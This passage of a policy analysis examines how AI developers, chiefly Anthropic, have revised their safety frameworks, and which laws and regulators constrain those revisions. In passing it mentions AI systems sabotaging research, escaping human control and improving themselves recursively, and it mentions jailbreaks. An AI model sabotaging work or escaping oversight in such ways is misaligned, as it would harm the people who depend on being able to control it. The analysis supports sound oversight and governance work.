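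### Old commitments loosened, new ones added

Across all twelve revisions, 306 existing commitments changed materially, and developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them (75 per cent). The counts in the paper's main table add up to 307, but the percentage is the same. Excluding changes that went in both directions lowers the share to 70 per cent.

These percentages exclude 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up only about 48 per cent of all material changes. Whether a framework became stronger overall depends on what the new, changed and removed commitments require, since several new commitments to write reports would not make up for the loss of a commitment to withhold a dangerous model.

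On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the two figures are close, at 33 and 30 per cent. The gap on the strict reading therefore comes mostly from partial announcements, which account for 37 per cent of weakenings and 22 per cent of strengthenings. Developers mentioned the subject of a change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but they were less likely to make the direction clear when the change was a weakening.

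This pattern holds in seven of the eight revisions that had an account, but four of the eight had at most four strengthenings each. The paper reports that a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.022). However, the test treats changes as independent, and those in the same revision share one account and probably the same writers. Zhu raises this objection to a similar test elsewhere in the paper, and it applies equally here. The difference is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

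If changelogs leave out weakenings more often than other changes, that wouldn't prove that developers are hiding them. Writers who don't know what other teams have changed will leave gaps, but these shouldn't fall more often on weakenings. A company that wants to look careful would have a reason to be vague about weakenings, but the writers might also just be more enthusiastic about what they have added. The paper draws no conclusion about motive.

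### How much depends on the coder

One person designed the measure, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the independent checks, so no other human coded the documents. Anthropic, which develops Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments. Their coding matched the original almost perfectly on which changes were material, but less well on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent. There they scored 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Their strict rates for the sample were close to the original, at 52 and 55 per cent against 58.

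The lenient rate depends more on coding decisions than the strict rate does. It fell from 53 to 30 per cent when Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. The finding that readers could not identify most changes is therefore more reliable than the finding that developers left out three in ten changes entirely.

Both rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If an account covers one of two changes, the strict rate is 50 per cent. If the coder splits the missing change into three, the rate rises to 75 per cent. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, treating a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate was 49 per cent.

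No comparable figure exists for other kinds of rules, such as privacy policies or building standards, so it is unclear whether 64 per cent is unusually high.

### When the text changes but practice may not

The number of changes doesn't show how serious they are. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management, and they looked more closely at the wording of two revisions that appeared during the scoring. xAI revised its framework between February and August 2025, and Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to 3.0 that September.

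| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test its safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI progress accelerating substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Progress accelerating substantially "from historical rates" |
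| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" and revised threat models | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils review decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does so |

Both of xAI's changes turned a duty into an option. Google DeepMind's new threshold is harder to classify because removing the example of a doubling could let the company wait for a larger acceleration or lead it to act on a smaller one. Outsiders would also find it harder to show that a model had crossed the threshold, which makes it easier to reinterpret, although Google DeepMind's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened".

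Stelling and colleagues warn that a change in the text may not reflect a change in practice. A company might improve its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, or do the reverse. Without a changelog or stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision reflects learning or backsliding.

A change in wording can matter even when practice stays the same. If xAI keeps using outside testers but no longer promises to, its models may be just as safe as before. But if xAI then stops, staff and customers could not call that a breach, and they may have little warning.

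Both studies found that Google DeepMind weakened many of its commitments in version 3.0. Zhu used examples from the earlier study to guide the coding, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the studies were independent.

### Scoring a promise that can change

Comparing versions of a framework cannot reveal whether a company breached it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether sixteen companies kept the eight voluntary commitments they agreed with the US government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

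The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance, so it doesn't prove a breach. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish information.

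The commitments changed as more companies joined. In July 2023 they covered models more powerful than the industry frontier. The September wording covered any model more powerful than its own developer's previous best. This made the commitments stricter for a company behind the frontier, because its next model would be covered even if competitors already had better ones.

Amendments can make compliance scores misleading. Suppose a company makes ten promises and keeps six, for a score of 60 per cent. If it deletes the four it broke, its score rises to 100 per cent without any change in its behaviour. Zhu recommends that researchers state which version of a framework they scored, and score it again after each revision. Researchers could also keep scoring the company against all ten original promises and publish both scores.

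## How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been revised

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since publishing it in September 2023. It dates every version, lists the old ones on its website and usually explains what it changed, so outsiders can follow its amendments more closely than those of other AI developers.

### The amendment clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It includes a procedure for changing the policy.

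1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, propose a change.
2. The board approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.
3. Anthropic publishes the new version "prior to or on its effective date" and records the differences in a changelog.

Anthropic can publish a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy and act on it the same day. As in version 2.2, the board can approve changes without the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent, weakening the policy is no harder than strengthening it, and Anthropic doesn't have to give reasons for a change.

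The trust has more power over some decisions made under the policy than over the policy itself. Anthropic needs the trust's approval to choose outside reviewers. Both the board and the trust must also approve any risk report that relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models are dangerous anyway. If the trust refused, the board could consult it and then remove the approval requirement from the policy.

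Anthropic has already slightly loosened the clause on publishing revisions. In version 2.2, it promised to publish a new version of the policy before that version took effect. Now it may publish on the same day. The practical difference is small, since "before" could have meant an hour before, but Anthropic did not mention the change in the policy's changelog or in its announcement of version 3.0.

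| Version | Effective date | Days since the last version | Redline | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | No | Looser testing rules, new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | No | More detailed thresholds, one planning duty dropped |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Yes | Narrower security standard |
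| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | No | Complete rewrite, pause commitment dropped |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Yes | AI research threshold reworded |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Yes | New powers for the trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Yes | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons reworded |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Yes | AI research threshold reworded again |

### Version 2.0: admitted shortfalls and looser tests

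When Anthropic released version 2.0, it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0.

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tests named in the policy without amending the policy, which was arguably a breach because the wording was ambiguous.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several answers.
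- Tests in one area weren't designed to show the required safety margin, under which a model should stay below the danger threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. In three of the four cases, it changed the rule to fit what it had done. For the late tests, it extended the interval to six months; for the unapproved tests, it clarified the text; and for the missing safety margin, it asked only for informal estimates. For the missing techniques, it began tracking the gaps systematically.

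Dropping the sixfold margin is the best example of learning, because Anthropic had found that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Doubling the test interval is harder to justify, since a grace period of a few days would have covered the three-day overrun. Anthropic also argued that the three-month deadline had made its teams test often rather than thoroughly. That is plausible, and Anthropic could hardly have known it before trying. But the new rule was also more convenient for the company, and outsiders couldn't check how much the tests improved.

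Version 2.0 loosened other rules too. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would automatically have needed stricter safeguards. Under version 2.0, this ability only prompted further testing, because Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it first considered didn't warrant those safeguards. Version 2.0 also strengthened the policy, mainly by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

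Anthropic admitted the shortfalls voluntarily, which few companies in the climate studies did. However, it published the list on the day the new rules took effect, so outsiders had little chance to comment beforehand.

### Version 2.2: a narrower standard, eight days before its first use

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs). ASL-3 covers models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and includes a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights.

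The first version of the ASL-3 security standard excluded attacks by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

Anthropic explained in the changelog that ASL-3 addresses the danger of many people getting access to an unguarded model, which a *jailbreak* (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) is more likely to cause than a theft. Few employees would be capable of stealing the weights, so Anthropic thought employees added little to the risk. The standard also applied to a threshold for AI research, but there the main worry was sabotage by the AI system itself.

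This is a real argument, and critics can dispute it because Anthropic wrote it down and published a redline. But Anthropic cited no new evidence and could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard seven months earlier. Companies probably examine a rule more closely when they are about to apply it, so the timing alone doesn't show bad faith. Still, outsiders had eight days to object to the change before a model depended on it.

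Anthropic may have had an alternative to relaxing its standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2, required the company to reduce interim risk to "acceptable levels" if it couldn't put the full ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, until it could. Anthropic could have tried to apply this rule to the gap in its insider protection and kept the stricter standard as a goal.

In version 2.1, released six weeks before version 2.2, Anthropic dropped another commitment. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so its first ASL-3 model would soon have made the ASL-4 tests due. Anthropic replaced this promise with a general commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The changelog inside the policy covers both the old promise and the new one, but the summary on Anthropic's website mentions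 only the new one.

### Version 3.0: the end of the pause commitment

In the changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic described its central commitment as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with two lists: measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

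Anthropic also began publishing a risk report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains public goals rather than firm commitments. An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
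| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |

Neither duty applies if a single close competitor is careless, which is the situation people worry about most. Anthropic itself also judges the evidence, and it expects that it often won't have enough.

The default under uncertainty has also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to hold a model back unless it could invoke the escape clause about a reckless rival. Now it can go ahead unless the evidence shows that one of these two situations exists, so it no longer has to pause when nobody knows how careful the competitors are.

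### The collective action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a *collective action problem*, in which parties acting alone cannot get a result they could all get by acting together.

1. The risk from AI depends on what all developers do.
2. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The careful developer then loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence the industry.
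4. A pause by one developer could therefore make the world less safe.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Suppose that a careful developer creates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and two careless ones create 3 per cent each. Adding these for simplicity gives a total of 7. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls to 6. If it continues, and its research and example reduce each rival's risk by a fifth, the total is 1 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 5.8, so continuing is slightly safer. If they reduce each rival's risk by only a tenth, the total is 1 + 2.7 + 2.7 = 6.4, and pausing is safer. Anthropic did not estimate the size of this effect when it announced version 3.0, and a company that earns money by continuing has a reason to overestimate it.

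Anthropic also revised the policy because it expected that some safeguards for more capable models would be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be coordinating on safety by the time models became this capable, but the political climate had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

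Some of these reasons are better than others by the test of time inconsistency. Anthropic predicted competition in 2023, when its first policy included an escape clause in case a rival acted recklessly. Anthropic had less reason to expect that tests would be so inconclusive or that governments would do so little.

Anthropic's record gives mixed support to Williams and Freund's argument that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a high threshold had been crossed. In 2025, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, before it was sure they were necessary, but it also found their cost reasonable. The temptation to avoid declaring a threshold crossed would have been greater at the higher levels, where compliance might have stopped the company's work altogether.

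### Whether the old policy was ever binding

Holden Karnofsky defended version 3.0 in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he acknowledged that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses.

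Critics object that people acted on the impression that the policy was firm. According to thezvi, version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky's defence is correct about the text but doesn't fully answer this complaint. If Anthropic knew people were reading the policy as firmer than it was, it could have corrected them before they chose a job or a policy position because of it.

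Anthropic's account of its strategy suggests that this reliance was valuable to the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, so that those companies will copy it. This approach depends on employees trusting that the practice will last. Anyone who moved to Anthropic because of the pause commitment can't easily undo that decision.

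Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They also value the roadmap and risk reports, but note that both still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. In their view, whether the change is good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

The timing of version 3.0 can be used to defend or criticize the revision. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, having to pause while careless competitors went ahead, had "not yet arisen". Amending a rule before it blocks anything is less suspicious than amending it when it is holding up a finished model. However, Anthropic's models were approaching the old thresholds. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but that this was becoming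 "increasingly difficult" to rule out. Crossing the lower threshold required a written argument about the risks from the model's own goals, which Anthropic published anyway, and crossing the higher one required safeguards stricter than ASL-3.

### What Anthropic has strengthened

Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They see a nearly unredacted version of the report and can publish anything except confidential information.

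At least one reviewer has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated R&D. Such a review can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop it from proceeding, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a risk assessment is good enough.

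In February 2026 Anthropic also expanded the ways staff can report possible breaches of the policy, and published the new rules in March. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose, at least in general terms, where the public version of a risk report leaves something out. The same revision reduced the number of people who can check those omissions. Previously all staff with regular clearance could read the full report, but now Anthropic is only required to share it with 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. That is a reasonable concern, but the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version is misleading.

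The roadmap's rule for changes is better than the policy's in one respect. Anthropic promises to "strive" not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. This rules out one bad reason for weakening a goal, much as SBTi rules out ordinary cost, although Anthropic promises only to try. Old goals also remain online. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows the original wording of a goal to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It also shows the original deadline, 1 January 2027, and the date Anthropic met the goal, 6 October 2026. Readers can therefore compare a success with what Anthropic first promised.

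### Version 3.4 and the AI research threshold

Anthropic has had trouble defining the point at which AI dangerously accelerates AI research. It introduced a threshold for this in version 2.0, split it in two in version 2.1, and reworded it in versions 3.1 and 3.4.

Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the first meaning, a harder standard to meet because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic described the edit on its website as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog.

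Under version 3.4, a company-wide acceleration meets the threshold only if all of the following are true:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- That progress is also twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- AI has plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

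Anthropic measures progress by multiplication, so doubling a rate of ninefold growth a year means growing 81-fold in a year, as much as two years at the original rate.

The second condition can make a large difference. Suppose progress peaked at ninefold a year in the past, would now have slowed to threefold without AI, and stays at ninefold with AI. AI has doubled the rate, because two years of threefold growth now happen in one. But progress is no faster than its past peak, so the threshold is not met.

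A company could depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold for automated research. Anthropic argued that AI might just be offsetting a slowdown elsewhere in such a case, and that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement. This distinction is sensible, but it leaves that dependence below the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi observes that the thresholds have changed from simple statements to more detailed ones. More detail can make a breach easier to identify, but each added condition also makes the threshold harder to cross.

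Anthropic soon had to apply the new definition. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed models as of 15 July, seven days after version 3.4 took effect, and put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. The report also has a section on recent changes to the policy, which gives readers a second record of them.

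METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. The result was close enough that the wording of the definition could decide it, and Anthropic had rewritten the definition a week earlier. Anthropic didn't say in the changelog whether the old wording would have given a different result.

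### Meeting the threshold in November 2026

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

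Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic also kept METR from publishing some of its forecasts for future models, on the grounds that they could help competitors. Readers learned of the decision but couldn't examine much of the evidence behind it.

The declaration gives some support to the incentive argument for version 3.0, since Anthropic declared a threshold once doing so no longer risked a mandatory pause. But companies also have legal reasons to disclose important facts to investors, and AI had advanced a great deal since February, so it isn't clear that the new policy led to the declaration.

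The declaration doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and outside review of its risk reports. The strictest duties, including the two conditional duties to delay, depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning that the model itself crosses the threshold. Anthropic declared that its rate of progress had crossed the threshold but didn't name a model that had, so it is unclear whether those duties apply yet. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who also proposes amendments, decides questions of interpretation.

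Version 2.2 would have required safeguards stricter than ASL-3 for a model that crossed the comparable threshold, and would have committed Anthropic to holding the model back until they were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment, and less than nine months later it said its progress had reached this stage.

### What the procedure constrained

The amendment procedure has made Anthropic's changes visible. Critics of versions 2.2 and 3.0 could work from dated texts and written reasons, although Zhu counted many changes that the account of version 3.0 did not identify. Concern about outsiders' reactions may also have kept Anthropic from taking a less honest route. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but rejected that option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

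The procedure did much less to control the timing of changes. Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before first using it, and redefined a threshold seven days before the date of its next assessment. It gave reasons and a redline for both changes, as well as complying with the amendment clause.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the trust has improved several drafts in private or approved everything it saw. The clause doesn't require the company to publish the trust's advice or disclose whether the trust agreed.

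### Pledges made in essays

Some of Anthropic's newest pledges are outside the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow how fast they improve AI so that safety work can keep up. In a second essay on 30 November, he reported several steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

The largest change was a delay of at least six weeks in starting to train Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco,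 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

The delay is good evidence for the defenders of version 3.0, because Anthropic slowed down when its policy didn't require it to. The delay is what Fearon calls a sunk cost. It shows that Anthropic was willing to give up some of its lead in November 2026, when Amodei thought leading American developers were rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can infer less from it about what Anthropic will do next time, when a delay could mean giving up more.

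Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Anthropic still has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research the promise covers. Amodei described the waiting period as an experiment.

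In the same essay, he proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. The collective action argument would explain the difference, since a law would also bind competitors.

Häggström (2026) rejects that argument in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. He also calculates that if AI were six generations away from escaping human control, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. His moral argument depends on how likely such a disaster is, and it assumes that a pause by one company would delay it, which Anthropic disputes. His arithmetic is a fair objection to treating the wait as a safeguard in itself, but it is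 weaker if evaluators use the 14 days to find problems that lead to a longer delay.

Version 3.4, which was still the current policy two days after the essay, includes neither the training delay nor the 14-day wait. Amodei calls the voluntary measures "first steps" that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". The policy's amendment clause covers only changes to the policy, so Anthropic could shorten or end the wait without a board vote, consultation with the trust or a changelog entry. If Anthropic moved the wait into the policy, changing it would require all three, but the company could still publish a change and start using a new model for research the same day.

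## What law, company charters and regulators already require of a revision

A developer that revises its own safety framework is still subject to some rules it cannot change. California has regulated these revisions since January 2026, the European Union covers them in a code of practice, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Consumer and securities law can also apply to a changed promise, and some companies have given an outside body power over the board.

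### California: an explanation within 30 days

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its strictest duties on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to it, they must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

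SB 53 does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so each developer initially decides which changes it has to report. The law also doesn't require a list of changes, and Zhu's figures don't show that developers' accounts became more complete after it took effect.

Suppose a developer raises a danger threshold on 1 March and on the same day releases a model that the old threshold would have blocked. Under SB 53, it has until 31 March to publish the new threshold and its reasons. The law also requires a report with each new model, including a summary of the risk assessment, so an attentive reader might notice signs of the change earlier. But the model could be on sale for a month before the public sees the new threshold. The law doesn't specify whether the old or the new threshold binds the company during that month.

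California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Lawmakers cut this maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Fines for several violations could add up, and an investigation would be embarrassing, but a single fine is unlikely to change a decision about a profitable model.

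SB 53 could still give an amendment clause some force. A developer must describe in its framework how it will update the framework, and must comply with what it has written. If it promised 90 days' notice before any weakening and gave only 10 days, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The developer could avoid this by deleting the promise first, unless the clause also covered changes to itself. If it did, SB 53 would support the clause somewhat as a British statute supported section 7A in New South Wales. The support would be weaker, because a fine does not restore the old text and a court might read the duty to comply more narrowly.

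### The European code and the New York act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and they can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories agree to assess their safety framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate or that they aren't following it. Every update must include a changelog that gives the version number and date and describes how and why the framework changed. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has separate sections for what triggers an assessment, what the assessment covers and what changed.

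The Code has a shorter deadline than SB 53 and requires a changelog even for small updates. The changelog goes to the regulator, the AI Office, which has the expertise that Lohmann wanted in an audience. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine developers that breach the AI Act. The public may learn much less than the regulator, because signatories need to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where this helps to manage the risks.

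New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act closely follows California's law. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the same yearly review and the same 30-day deadline for publishing a material change with a justification. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the final version also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the penalties by 90%.

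New York's law, by contrast, gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might be able to define a material change, or require developers to list every one, without new legislation.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
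|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| After a change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Send the new text and changelog to the AI Office within 5 business days |
| Advance notice | None | None | None |
| Outside approval | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

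None of these rules would make a developer wait before weakening its pledge, but legislators have required advance notice in other fields. The US Credit CARD Act of 2009 requires card companies to give customers 45 days' notice of a significant change in terms, and generally bars them from applying a higher interest rate to money customers already owe. The second protection resembles a survival clause. However, cardholders have a contract and can close their accounts, while many of the people a safety pledge protects have no dealings with the developer.

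### When a changed promise misleads consumers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it has used this power against companies that rewrote their privacy policies.

Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had promised not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their consent. In 2003 it began renting the information out, and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC brought three charges in 2004:

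- Gateway broke its promise while the old policy was still in force.
- It unfairly applied the new policy to information it had collected under the old one.
- It broke a separate promise to tell customers about changes to the policy.

Gateway agreed to get customers' consent before applying such a change to information it had already collected, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned. The third charge matters most for an amendment clause because the FTC treated Gateway's failure to follow its own procedure for announcing changes as deceptive in itself.

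The FTC brought a larger case against Facebook, which in December 2009 made public some information that users had chosen to keep private, such as their lists of friends. The FTC objected that Facebook had changed its promise retroactively without users' consent. A settlement order that became final in 2012 required Facebook to get express consent before overriding privacy settings and to accept independent audits for 20 years. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so a first case mainly exposes the company to fines if it later violates the resulting order.

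Both companies held information that customers had provided under the old promise. A developer that loosens its testing rules for next year's models usually holds nothing comparable, so these cases probably wouldn't stop it from weakening a pledge openly. They are more useful against a developer that changes its practice before it changes the pledge's text, or that fails to give the notice it promised. Even then, the FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to affect consumers' choices, and an engineer who joined a company because of its pledge doesn't count as a consumer.

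The FTC is now investigating AI developers under the same law. According to the CBS News article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later in October that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It isn't publicly known whether the FTC is examining rewritten safety pledges.

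### What investors have to be told

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so shareholders can now sue the company if it misleads them about something important to their investment. For example, it would risk a lawsuit if it kept advertising a safety commitment that it had dropped and that investors cared about.

This kind of liability can lead a company to correct its disclosures, as Anthropic's prospectus shows. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph that investors received over 15 days. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its AI development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding its AI research threshold, and disclosed that it had met the threshold. Anthropic's safety policy does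 not impose a comparable duty to correct statements about thresholds.

Disclosure law exists to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers the risks to everyone else only briefly. Dropping an expensive safeguard may benefit shareholders, so a company might have little to warn them about.

The filing was also a poor guide to what Anthropic would do. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, the company announced that it had unilaterally delayed training its next model.

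Listed companies must also report certain events to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, within four business days. These events include changes to the code of ethics for top executives, but not changes to a safety framework. A company must report waivers of the code too, including implicit ones, where the company knows of a serious departure from the code and fails to act within a reasonable time. Technical edits are exempt, and the company may post the notice on its website instead of filing it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would cover some breaches as well as amendments, and would give developers four business days to report them rather than California's 30 days.

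### The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board

Anthropic only has to consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company's charter lets the trust elect directors, who vote on the change. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, in which a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes.

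The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that they are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. They are therefore much more independent of management than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

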